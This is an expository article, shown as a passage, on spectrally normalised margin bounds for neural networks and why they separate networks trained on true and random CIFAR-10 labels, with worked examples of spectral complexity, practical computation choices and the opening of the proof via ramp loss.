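# Spectrally normalised margin bounds and the difference between true and random labels on CIFAR-10

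## The puzzle of random labels and the idea of a margin

A spectrally normalised margin bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to examples will also work on new cases. It gives an upper limit on how often a neural network errs on new inputs, using two things measured after training: how decisively the network gets its training examples right, and how large its weights are. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved the bound that gave the family its name and tried it on a puzzle that another group had posed the year before, about networks that memorise meaningless labels.

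The puzzle concerns image classification, mostly on the data set CIFAR-10. This contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A network's training error is the share of training images that it misclassifies. Its test error is the share it misclassifies of the test images, which it never saw in training. This estimates the probability that it misclassifies a new image from the same source, and in the theorems "test error" means that probability itself. The generalisation gap, which Bartlett and his co-authors call excess risk, is test error minus training error. Throughout, $n$ is the number of training examples.

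A generalisation bound guarantees that, with high probability over the draw of the training sample, test error is at most some quantity computed from the sample and the network. A bound of 1 or more is true but vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 1.

### The randomisation test

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard networks on them. They used the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), without changing its settings. SGD adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. The networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two well-known convolutional networks, and two multilayer perceptrons, which are plainer networks, with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Each network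 had between 24 and 35 weights per training image.

With data augmentation and weight decay switched off, Zhang and colleagues measured these accuracies, in per cent:

| Network | Weights | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
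| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On the larger ImageNet dataset, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without being tuned for the task. Networks also fitted images of pure noise, and started to converge on them sooner than on photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues guess that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which would make arbitrary labels easier to fit.

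They also varied the amount of label corruption, replacing each label with a random class with probability $p$. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every $p$, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as $p$ increased. So a single network can learn whatever signal is left in the labels and memorise the noise.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation, which discourages overly complicated fits, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training and test accuracy. They tested weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, here random crops. Both helped a little. Inception reached 89.05% test accuracy with both and 85.75% with neither, while AlexNet reached 81.22% and 76.07% respectively. Replacing the three-layer perceptron with Inception, with no regularisation on either,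 raised test accuracy by 33 points. With weight decay, Inception and the perceptrons still fitted random labels, though AlexNet failed to converge on them.

### What needs explaining

If the label of a new image is drawn uniformly from ten classes, every classifier is wrong 90% of the time on average, so the random-label network is bound to fail on new images. The surprise is that its training error was practically zero. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that if SGD only ever reaches fairly simple functions, however many others the network could express, then training error and test error should stay close together. Since test error on random labels has to be about 90%, training error should have been high too.

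The true-label and random-label networks therefore share the features that made a small gap seem natural for the first: design, optimiser, number of weights and perfect fit. Yet Inception's gap is about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random labels. The question is which measurable property of the trained network and its training data together distinguishes the two cases.

In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), Zhang and colleagues restated their work as a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. A measure that takes the same value on natural and randomised data cannot be a good one. The test is useful but quite coarse. Training time passes it, since random labels take longer to fit. The rank of the weight matrices (roughly, the number of independent directions in which a layer acts) seems to pass it too. *From the Loss Landscape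 to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the comparison on three kinds of network and found that inner layers had low rank with true labels and much higher rank with random ones. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that even networks that had memorised the same random labels differed substantially on unseen images.

Telling two networks apart is therefore a weak test of a measure. Three claims about normalised margins should be kept separate. The first is that the theorem about them is true, the second is that they track the generalisation gap from network to network, and the third is that they explain the gap, so that a network generalises well because its normalised margins are large.

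### Why a measure of the whole class fails

The classical way to bound the gap is to measure how flexible a whole class of classifiers is. A class of yes-or-no classifiers *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points, some member of the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter three points that form a triangle but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the standard bound for a class of VC dimension $V$ is

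$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{V/n}.$$

For networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$), the VC dimension is known almost exactly. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that with $W$ weights in $L$ layers the largest possible VC dimension lies, up to constants, between $WL\log(W/L)$ and $WL\log W$. This range depends only on the architecture, not on the labels or the trained values of the weights. An AlexNet trained on true labels and one trained on random labels have the same $V$, the same $n$ and nearly the same training error, so they get the same bound.

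The number they share is also vacuous. Take $V$ to be merely the number of weights, 1.39 million for the small AlexNet, and $\sqrt{V/n}$ is about 5.3. Better constants would not rescue it. The VC guarantee holds for every possible source of data, including one that hands out labels at random, and there the gap really is 90 points. No valid bound of this type can fall below 0.9 for these networks. (With ten classes a close relative called the Natarajan dimension takes the place of $V$, and the argument is unchanged.)

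Rademacher complexity is a more refined measure, but it has the same problem. It measures how well, on average, the best member of the class can match random labels of $+1$ and $-1$ attached to the actual training images. This is nearly the same as the randomisation test, and *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses accuracy on random labels as a practical stand-in for Rademacher complexity. If a class can fit any labels, its complexity is close to the maximum of 1, whatever the true labels are. Uniform stability, which measures how sensitive a training algorithm is to replacing a single example, does not depend on the labelling either.

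All of this counts against measures of the *whole* class. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a standard way round it, which is to take a nested sequence of smaller classes, say networks with weights up to size 1, up to size 2 and so on, and prove a bound for each. If each bound is loosened slightly, they all hold at once, and the trained network gets the bound of the smallest class that contains it. The bound can therefore depend on a property of the trained network, such as the size of its weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues note, following the statistician Mikhail Belkin, that the random-label results do not by themselves rule out data-dependent bounds such as margin bounds.

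Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the random-label result was less surprising than people took it to be. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of statistical model, also fits CIFAR-10 perfectly when some of the labels are altered, and its test error also rises gradually as more of them change. Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on how far the trained solution departs from a preference fixed before training, already pass the randomisation test. These bounds can also be informative in absolute terms. Dziugaite (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained nonvacuous ones for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of examples. Wilson's argument seems right as far as it goes, and it makes margins one of several candidates for explaining the difference between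 true and random labels.

### Margin, spectral norm and Lipschitz constant

A classifier for ten classes produces ten numbers and picks the class with the largest. The *margin* on an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest output for any other class. If a network shown a photograph of a cat outputs 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and less for every other class, the margin is 1.5. If the photograph had been of a dog, the same outputs would give a margin of −1.5. A positive margin means a correct answer, but two networks with zero training error can still have margins of very different sizes.

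The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. Take

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $A_1$ sends $(1,0)$ to $(3,4)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(0,5)$, stretching each by a factor of 5. But it sends $(1,1)$, whose length is 1.41, to $(3,9)$, whose length is 9.49, stretching it by a factor of 6.71. It stretches no vector by a larger factor, so its spectral norm, which is also its largest singular value, is 6.71.

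The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the stretching in a ReLU network comes from its weight matrices, and the product of their spectral norms is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. The product is usually larger than the constant itself. Suppose $A_1$ feeds two ReLUs and the output is the first unit minus the second, so that $A_2=(1,\,-1)$, with spectral norm 1.41. The product is then 9.49. Checking each combination of active and inactive units gives a true Lipschitz constant of 6.40, because $A_1$ does not map the direction it stretches most onto the direction that $A_2$ stretches most.

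The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant is a kind of safety distance. If a network has Lipschitz constant $K$ and margin $\gamma$ on some image, changing its answer requires changing the image by at least $\gamma/(\sqrt2\,K)$. (The $\sqrt2$ appears because one output may fall while another rises.) A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee a large safety distance if the function is very steep.

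### Margin theory before 2017

Researchers hoped that margins might explain generalisation long before the random-label puzzle. In the late 1980s, the rule of thumb was that the training set has to grow with the network. Baum and Haussler, in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1988), derived sample sizes that grow at least as fast as the number of weights. In practice, networks repeatedly generalised with fewer training examples than this rule required.

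Support vector machines were an early and rather extreme violation. They map inputs into a space with very many dimensions and separate two classes there with the flat surface that leaves the widest gap between them. When the weight vector $w$ is scaled so that the nearest points on either side get outputs $+1$ and $-1$, the gap has width $2/\lVert w\rVert$, so a shorter weight vector means a wider gap. In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) trained these machines on 7,300 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. As they raised the degree of the mapping from 2 to 7, the number of dimensions rose from about 33,000 to about $10^{16}$, but the error on 2,000 test digits fell from 4.7% to 4.3%. Limiting the length of $w$ can keep the VC dimension far below that of the set of all flat surfaces, which grows with the number of dimensions.

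Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996), carried the idea over to neural networks. The result covers networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs stay within fixed limits, where the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most $A$. Test error is then at most the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right by less than a chosen margin, plus a term that shrinks like

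$$(cA)^{L(L+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}},$$

with $L$ layers, $d$ input coordinates and a constant $c$. The number of hidden units does not appear, so a network may be as wide as one likes provided that its weights stay small. The price is an exponent that grows with the square of the depth. And as Zhang and colleagues point out, the result does not apply to ReLU networks, which by 2016 were the ones that needed explaining.

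Striking evidence came from boosting, a method that trains many simple classifiers in turn, each with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines them by weighted vote. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) boosted decision trees on a letter-recognition task. After five trees the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4%. After 1,000 trees, which had more than two million nodes in total, the test error had fallen to 3.1%, although the growing number of parameters would suggest that it should rise. The margin here is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong one. It kept rising long after the training error reached zero. At five trees 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and at 100 trees none did.

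Schapire and colleagues supported this with a theorem. For any threshold $\theta$, test error is at most the share of training examples with margin below $\theta$, plus a term of order $\sqrt{\log n\,\log|H|/(n\theta^2)}$, where $|H|$ is the number of possible trees. The bound does not depend on the number of trees in the vote. This is because the proof uses a small committee of trees, drawn at random in proportion to their voting weights. On an example with a large margin, the committee almost always agrees with the full vote, so it is enough to count the possible committees, and there are comparatively few of those. Schapire and colleagues admitted that their bounds were too loose for quantitative prediction, and Leo Breiman soon disputed the explanation with an algorithm that produced larger margins and worse test error.

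The margin has a natural unit in both support vector machines, where it is the length of the weight vector, and boosting, where the votes sum to one. A ReLU network has no such unit. Multiplying its last weight matrix by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. Perhaps unsurprisingly, then, Bartlett and colleagues found that the raw margins of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 had similar distributions for true and random labels. The margins needed to be normalised, and their theorem specifies the quantity to divide them by.

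## What the 2017 theorem says and how to compute a normalised margin

Bartlett and colleagues proved their bound for networks that alternate weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_L$ with fixed nonlinear functions $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_L$. Starting from the input $z_0=x$, layer $i$ computes

$$z_i=\sigma_i(A_i z_{i-1}),$$

and the last of these vectors, $z_L$, is the network's output $F_A(x)$.

Each $\sigma_i$ must map zero to zero and have a known Lipschitz constant $\rho_i$. ReLU meets both conditions, with $\rho_i=1$. The training examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution, which can be anything, as with the VC guarantee.

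### The statement

Choose a threshold $\gamma>0$. With high probability over the draw of the training sample, test error is at most the share of training examples with margin $\gamma$ or less, plus a complexity term. The complexity term rises with the size of the weights and the length of the input vectors, and falls as $\gamma$ or the number of examples grows. A last term, usually small, allows for an unlucky sample. In symbols, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

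$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\widehat{\mathcal R}_\gamma+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\lVert X\rVert\,R_A}{\gamma\,n}\ln W+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\widehat{\mathcal R}_\gamma$ is at most the share of training examples with margin $\gamma$ or less. The norm $\lVert X\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the $n$ inputs, and $R_A$ is the spectral complexity of the weights. $W$, which earlier stood for the number of weights, is now the width of the widest layer, counting the input as a layer. The $\tilde O$ notation omits a constant and some further logarithms, which are large.

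The guarantee holds for every network of the given design and every $\gamma$ at once. It must cover every network because the trained weights depend on the sample, so a guarantee for one network fixed in advance would not apply to the trained one. Because it also covers every $\gamma$, one can try many values on the trained network and keep whichever gives the lowest bound.

Choosing $\gamma$ involves a trade-off. Suppose 2% of the training margins are below 1 and 10% are below 5. Moving $\gamma$ from 1 to 5 adds 8 percentage points to the first term and divides the complexity term by 5, which lowers the bound only if the complexity term falls by more than 0.08. A few tiny margins, from odd or mislabelled photographs, have little effect on the bound because $\gamma$ can be set above them. If the bound used the smallest margin instead, one such photograph could make it much larger.

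The data norm $\lVert X\rVert$ grows with the sample size $n$. If the inputs have typical length $B$, then $\lVert X\rVert=B\sqrt n$, and the complexity term becomes $BR_A\ln W/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. This term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ rather than $1/n$, and only if $R_A$ and the margins stay constant as the training set grows. Each CIFAR-10 image is a vector of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, so its length is at most 55.4 and $\lVert X\rVert/n$ is at most 0.25.

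Including $\lVert X\rVert$ also removes the effect of units. Someone who stores pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 can divide the first weight matrix by 255 and get the same outputs. If $M_1=0$ (in the notation below), $R_A$ is then 255 times smaller and $\lVert X\rVert$ is 255 times larger, so their product does not change.

### Spectral complexity

Write $\lVert A\rVert_\sigma$ for the spectral norm and $\lVert A\rVert_{2,1}$ for the (2,1) norm, the sum of the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's columns. Then

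$$R_A=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\rho_i\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\lVert A_i^\top-M_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}}{\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The first bracket is the upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant from the previous section. It is a product, so it can grow very fast with depth. For example, eight layers with spectral norm 2 give a product of 256.

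The second bracket is the correction factor. We take the reference matrices $M_i$ to be zero for now. Because the formula transposes $A_i$, the (2,1) norm adds up the lengths of the rows of $A_i$, each of which holds the weights into one unit. The matrix $A_1$ from the previous section has rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$, with lengths 3 and 6.40, so the sum is 9.40. Dividing by the spectral norm of 6.71 gives 1.40.

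This ratio measures roughly how many units share the layer's strength. It equals 1 if a single row holds all the weights, and it equals the width $m$ if the layer is a multiple of the $m\times m$ identity matrix. An inequality in Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* implies that the correction factor lies between $L^{3/2}$ and $L^{3/2}m$. Depth and width can therefore affect the bound through this sum, even though they appear explicitly only inside logarithms, as Bartlett and colleagues advertise.

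The powers come from the proof, which approximates the network layer by layer and divides a fixed total error among the layers. The bound is smallest when each layer's share is proportional to its ratio to the power 2/3, and the outer power of 3/2 restores the original scale. With ratios of 8 and 1, the factor is $(4+1)^{3/2}=11.2$, compared with a plain sum of 9. With $L$ equal ratios, the factor is $L^{3/2}$ times their common value.

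The reference matrices let the bound measure how far each layer has moved from a natural starting point. One has to choose them before seeing the training data. AlexNet has no obvious starting point, so Bartlett and colleagues set $M_i=0$. A ResNet's layers, however, add their output to their input, so a layer that has learned nothing passes its input along unchanged, and the natural reference is the identity matrix.

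The choice of reference matrices $M_i$ can greatly change $R_A$. For fifty identity layers, each 1,000 units wide, $R_A$ is about 354,000 with $M_i=0$ and 0 with $M_i=I$. Zero is the sensible answer, because a network whose weights never move from the reference matrices has not been fitted to the data. The initial weights are also a permissible reference, because they are drawn at random without using the training sample. However, the choice of reference does not affect the product of spectral norms, which would be about 117 if each of the fifty layers had spectral norm 1.1.

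### Why raw margins need a divisor

Scaling up the last weight matrix changes every margin and no prediction, as the previous section noted. The same goes for any layer, because a ReLU satisfies $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$ for any $c>0$, so a factor of $c$ in one weight matrix passes through to every output. (In a network with biases, the added constants of that layer and all later ones have to grow by $c$ too.)

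A valid bound that uses margins must also include a measure of the weights. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network fitted its random training labels perfectly, so all its margins were positive. Multiplying its last layer by a million would make every margin a million times larger but leave the test error at about 90%. $\gamma$ could then also be a million times larger with no more training examples below it. A bound that depended only on $\gamma$, $n$ and the data would be false because it would fall to almost zero while the test error stayed the same.

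The theorem supplies the missing divisor. Ignoring logarithms, the complexity term is

$$\frac{\lVert X\rVert R_A}{\gamma n}=\frac{1}{\bar\gamma},\qquad\text{where}\qquad \bar\gamma=\frac{\gamma}{R_A\lVert X\rVert/n}.$$

So the natural unit for a margin is $R_A\lVert X\rVert/n$, and the spectrally normalised margin of a training example $(x,y)$ is

$$\frac{F_A(x)_y-\max_{j\ne y}F_A(x)_j}{R_A\lVert X\rVert/n}.$$

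By the theorem, test error is at most the share of training examples with normalised margin $\bar\gamma$ or less, plus $C/\bar\gamma$. Here $C$ stands for the hidden constant and logarithms, and this form omits the small term for an unlucky sample.

The case for $R_A$ in particular rests on the proof, because any measure that grows tenfold when one layer grows tenfold would cancel the change equally well. The product of spectral norms by itself is one such measure. The thesis *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) also defines a Frobenius-normalised margin, which replaces each layer's largest singular value with the root mean square of its singular values. The thesis offers both versions only as candidate measures of complexity.

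Nor is the result a distance. Bartlett and colleagues described the margin in passing as the distance an input must travel before its label flips. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2017), the conference where the paper appeared, published alongside it, one referee objected that the theorem's margin is a gap between *outputs*, which is a different thing. The referee was right, although the two are related. Rearranged for $\rho_i=1$, the normalised margin is

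$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\text{product of spectral norms}}\times\frac{1}{\text{typical input length}}\times\frac{\sqrt n}{\text{correction factor}}.$$

The first fraction is, up to a factor of $\sqrt2$, a distance that the input can safely move. The second expresses that distance as a share of the input's length. The third is unrelated to distance and contains $\sqrt n$, so normalised margins from training sets of different sizes cannot be compared directly as safety distances.

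### A worked example

A small example network has two 4 by 4 layers, $A_1=2I$ and $A_2=I$, with ReLUs between them and nothing after the second. It doubles each of the four input coordinates, replaces negative values with zero and predicts the class with the largest output. Suppose the training set has 10,000 inputs of length 1, each with margin 1. One such input is $(0.911,\,0.411,\,0,\,0)$, labelled as the first class. Its outputs are 1.82, 0.82, 0 and 0, so its margin is $1.82-0.82=1$.

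The spectral norms are 2 and 1, with product 2. The rows of $A_1$ have length 2, so its (2,1) norm is 8, and that of $A_2$ is 4. With $M_i=0$ the ratios are $8/2=4$ and $4/1=4$. Each ratio to the power 2/3 is 2.52, the sum is 5.04, and $5.04^{3/2}=11.3$. So

$$R_A=2\times11.3=22.6.$$

This correction factor is the largest possible for two layers of width 4. The data norm is $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$, so $\lVert X\rVert/n=0.01$. The unit of margin is $22.6\times0.01=0.226$, and the normalised margin is $1/0.226=4.4$.

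Multiplying $A_1$ by 10 raises the product of spectral norms to 20 and leaves the ratios at 4, so $R_A$ becomes 226. The margins all become 10, so the normalised margins are still $10/2.26 \approx 4.4$.

This exact cancellation depends on setting $M_i=0$. If the reference is the identity instead, $A_2$ equals it and $A_1$ differs from it by $I$, whose (2,1) norm is 4. The table gives the results for both references.

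| Reference | First layer | $R_A$ | Raw margin | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_i=0$ | $2I$ | 22.6 | 1 | 4.4 |
| $M_i=0$ | $20I$ | 226 | 10 | 4.4 |
| $M_i=I$ | $2I$ | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| $M_i=I$ | $20I$ | 76 | 10 | 13.2 |

With the identity as reference, a change that affects no prediction nearly halves the normalised margin. Bartlett and colleagues touch on this problem when they note that rescaling the layers to balance their spectral norms could tighten the bound but would make the comparison with $M_i$ harder to interpret. The problem does not arise for AlexNet, where $M_i=0$.

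### The constants

The appendix of the 2017 paper contains a version of the theorem with explicit numbers, Lemma A.8, for the case where one fixes $\gamma$ and limits on all the norms in advance. Its complexity term is

$$72\,\ln(2W)\,\ln(n)\;\frac{\lVert X\rVert R_A}{\gamma n}.$$

In the example, $W=4$ and $n=10{,}000$, so $\ln(2W)=2.08$ and $\ln n=9.21$. The multiplier is $72\times2.08\times9.21\approx1{,}379$, and the complexity term is $1{,}379\times0.226\approx312$, which makes the bound vacuous. The rest of the bound adds little, since no training margin is below 1 and the remaining terms add about 0.04 at 95% confidence.

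The term shrinks slowly as the number of training examples $n$ grows. If $R_A$, the margin and the input length stay the same, the term is $3{,}388\,\ln(n)/\sqrt n$, which falls below 1 only when $n$ reaches about 5.8 billion.

Even 312 is somewhat too low, because it assumes that the norms of the trained network are known in advance. Lemma A.9 removes this assumption by the method of nested classes described earlier. It divides the possible values of $\gamma$, the data norm and the weight norms into a grid of cases, applies Lemma A.8 to each, and splits the permitted probability of failure among them. This doubles the constant to 144 and adds a small term to each norm, which raises the complexity term in the example to about 945. The added terms also mean that the complexity term is no longer exactly invariant, and it falls to about 837 after the tenfold scaling of $A_1$. The normalised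 margin is therefore a slightly idealised form of the quantity the theorem controls.

For a network this small, a bound based on the number of weights works much better. The network has 32 weights, and $\sqrt{32/10{,}000}$ is 0.06, against 0.23 for the margin term, with constants and logarithms omitted from both. If a margin bound has an advantage, it is in wide networks with far more weights than examples. The constants are large even there. For CIFAR-10, $W$ is at least 3,072 and $n$ is 50,000, so the multiplier is at least 6,800, and the bound gives no useful number unless normalised margins exceed that. Telgarsky's lecture notes describe the bound as "loose in practice".

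### Comparing two margin distributions

Bartlett and colleagues therefore make little use of the bound's numerical value. They normalise the margin of every training example and look at the whole distribution. For two networks of the same design, trained on the same number of images, we can plot the share of training examples with normalised margin at most $\bar\gamma$ against $\bar\gamma$. At any $\bar\gamma$, the second term of the bound, $C/\bar\gamma$, is the same for both networks apart from minor logarithmic differences, so the network with the lower curve there has the lower bound.

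If one curve is lower everywhere, its network has the better bound for any choice of $\bar\gamma$. If the curves cross, one has to find the best $\bar\gamma$ for each network separately, and the result depends on $C$. The published plots show smoothed densities instead of cumulative curves because densities are easier to read. In these plots, a distribution further to the right is better.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a true-label network's normalised margins are at most 2, compared with 60% of a random-label network's. At $\bar\gamma=2$, the true-label network's bound is 0.55 lower. But if $C$ is 6,800, the two bounds are about 3,400.05 and 3,400.60, and neither rules out any error rate, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even if both bounds were below 1, a smaller upper bound would not imply a lower error. The theorem explains why one might expect the network with larger normalised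 margins to generalise better, but it does not show that it must.

Without any experiment, the theorem implies a limit on the normalised margins of a network trained on random labels. Its test error is 90%, so with high probability the sum of $C/\bar\gamma$ and the share of its normalised margins up to $\bar\gamma$ is at least 0.9 for every $\bar\gamma$. Setting $\bar\gamma=2C$ shows that at least 40% of these margins are no larger than $2C$. This ceiling does not apply to a true-label network. With $C$ in the thousands, though, the ceiling is so high that it may never have any effect.

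Comparisons between different designs are less reliable, because $W$ and the correction factor also change. Another referee asked for an experiment comparing test error and normalised margins across very different architectures. The authors replied that spectral complexity does allow such comparisons, and that this was partly why they wanted a bound without explicit dependence on depth, but they used only versions of AlexNet in their own experiments.

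### Choices in a real computation

The formula assumes that each layer is a plain matrix, which isn't quite true of an image classifier, so two groups that both report "spectral" measures may have computed rather different numbers.

The spectral norm is hardest to compute for convolutional layers. Such a layer applies the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. This is still a linear map, so it has a matrix and a spectral norm, but for a 32 by 32 image with 64 channels (numbers per position) the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns. A common shortcut is to flatten the kernel into a small matrix and take the spectral norm of that. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, warn that the result is often quite different from the layer's true norm.

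The spectral norm of a flattened kernel can be much lower than that of the convolution itself. For example, a 3 by 3 blurring kernel with one channel and every weight equal to 1/9 flattens to a vector of length 1/3. If the kernel wraps around at the edges, an image of uniform brightness passes through unchanged, so the convolution's spectral norm is at least 1, and it is exactly 1. The flattened kernel's norm is therefore too low by a factor of 3, and with five such layers the product of spectral norms would be too low by a factor of 243.

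For convolutions that wrap around the image edges, Sedghi and colleagues proved that every singular value can be computed exactly. The method takes the Fourier transform of the kernel for each pair of input and output channels, forms one small matrix per frequency, and collects the singular values of all these matrices, which requires only two lines of code. Most real networks pad the image with zeros instead, so for them the result is only approximate. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) describes an alternative, power iteration, which starts with a random image and repeatedly applies the layer and then its transpose, turning the image towards the direction that the layer stretches most. This works with any treatment of the edges.

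*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) discusses an upper limit on the layer's spectral norm that takes little computation. It is the smallest spectral norm among four ways of flattening the kernel, multiplied by $\sqrt{hw}$ for an $h$ by $w$ kernel. For the blurring kernel this gives $3\times\tfrac13=1$, which is the exact value. The bound stays valid if an upper limit makes $R_A$ too large, whereas using the plain flattened norm can make the bound false.

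The (2,1) norm has a similar problem. The full matrix repeats the kernel once per position, so on a 32 by 32 image the blurring layer has 1,024 rows of length 1/3 and a (2,1) norm of 341, although it contains only nine weights. The 2017 bound does not account for this weight sharing. In *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019), Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues proved a bound in which each filter counts once, however often the layer applies it.

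The fixed functions $\sigma_i$ include max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small window. The Lipschitz constant of such a layer is 1 if the windows do not overlap, and the formula uses $\sqrt9=3$ if an input can belong to as many as nine windows. These factors do not affect the comparison between true-label and random-label networks of the same design, because they are the same for both.

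The theorem's formula for a network has no biases. One can include them by giving each layer an extra input fixed at 1 and treating the biases as an extra column of weights, but this changes every norm. Leaving them out of $R_A$ is simpler, but then the theorem does not strictly cover the network. Softmax, the function that turns outputs into probabilities, has to be left out because it does not map zero to zero, and because a margin between probabilities can never exceed 1. The margins therefore have to be computed from the outputs before softmax.

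Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, would make the calculation meaningless if ignored. One can scale up the weights in the layer before it with almost no effect on the network's outputs, so the norms of those weights mean little. Bartlett and colleagues switched it off. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), a large comparison of measures, trained networks with it and then merged its rescaling into the preceding convolution before computing the measures. The paper also avoided data augmentation, partly because the theorem requires independent examples and altered copies of the same image are not independent.

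The first preprint of the 2017 paper used the sum of the absolute values of all the weights as the norm in the correction factor. The published theorem improves on this by using the (2,1) norm, which is never larger and can be smaller by a factor of up to the square root of the matrix's dimension. The published figures still use the old norm. Bartlett and colleagues repeated variants of the experiments with both norms, and with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the summed squares of the weights), and found negligible differences.

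Later studies usually want a single number per network and not a distribution. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), the margin $\gamma$ is the 10th percentile over the training set, which amounts to accepting a first term of 0.1 in the bound. One of the spectral measures there is the logarithm of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\prod_i\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma^2\;\sum_i\lVert A_i-A_i^0\rVert_F^2/\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma^2}{\gamma^2n}},$$

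where $A_i^0$ is the layer at the start of training and $F$ marks the Frobenius norm. This keeps the product of spectral norms and the division by the margin, but it has squares where $R_A$ has powers of 2/3, and no data norm. On a single data set the missing data norm makes no difference to how the measure ranks networks. The change of powers and norms could, in principle. The ingredients remain in use: Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, include margins, spectral norms and distances from initialisation among the measures that they compute for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

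## How the bound is proved and where it loses tightness

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, bounds the gap between training and test error for a single network chosen before the sample is drawn. With probability $1-\delta$, the two errors are within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of each other. For 50,000 images and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.6 percentage points.

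Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a trained network, because its weights depend on the sample. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) explains that every network has some samples on which its training error is misleading. The inequality guarantees that these samples are rare for each network but does not identify them, so training might pick, for each sample, a network whose training error is misleading on that sample. Networks that memorise random labels are an example.

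The proof needs uniform convergence, meaning that for almost all training sets, training and test error are close for every function in a class at once. Bartlett and colleagues obtain it by replacing an infinite class of networks with a finite list that contains a close approximation to each one.

### Ramp loss and Rademacher complexity

The usual error count jumps from 0 to 1 as the margin crosses zero, so two networks with almost identical outputs can have different errors. This makes it hard to replace a network with a near neighbour. The ramp loss removes the jump. For a margin $m$ and threshold $\gamma$ it is

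$$\ell_\gamma(m)=\begin{cases}1 & m<0\\ 1-m/\gamma & 0\le m\le\gamma\\ 0 & m>\gamma.\end{cases}$$

With $\gamma=2$, an example with margin 1.5 has a ramp loss of 0.25. The ramp loss is never smaller than the classification error it replaces, so an upper bound on the expected ramp loss is also an upper bound on test error. The ramp loss is at most 1 for margins up to $\gamma$ and 0 for larger margins, so its training average, $\widehat{\mathcal R}_\gamma$ in the theorem, is at most the share of training examples with margin $\gamma$ or less.

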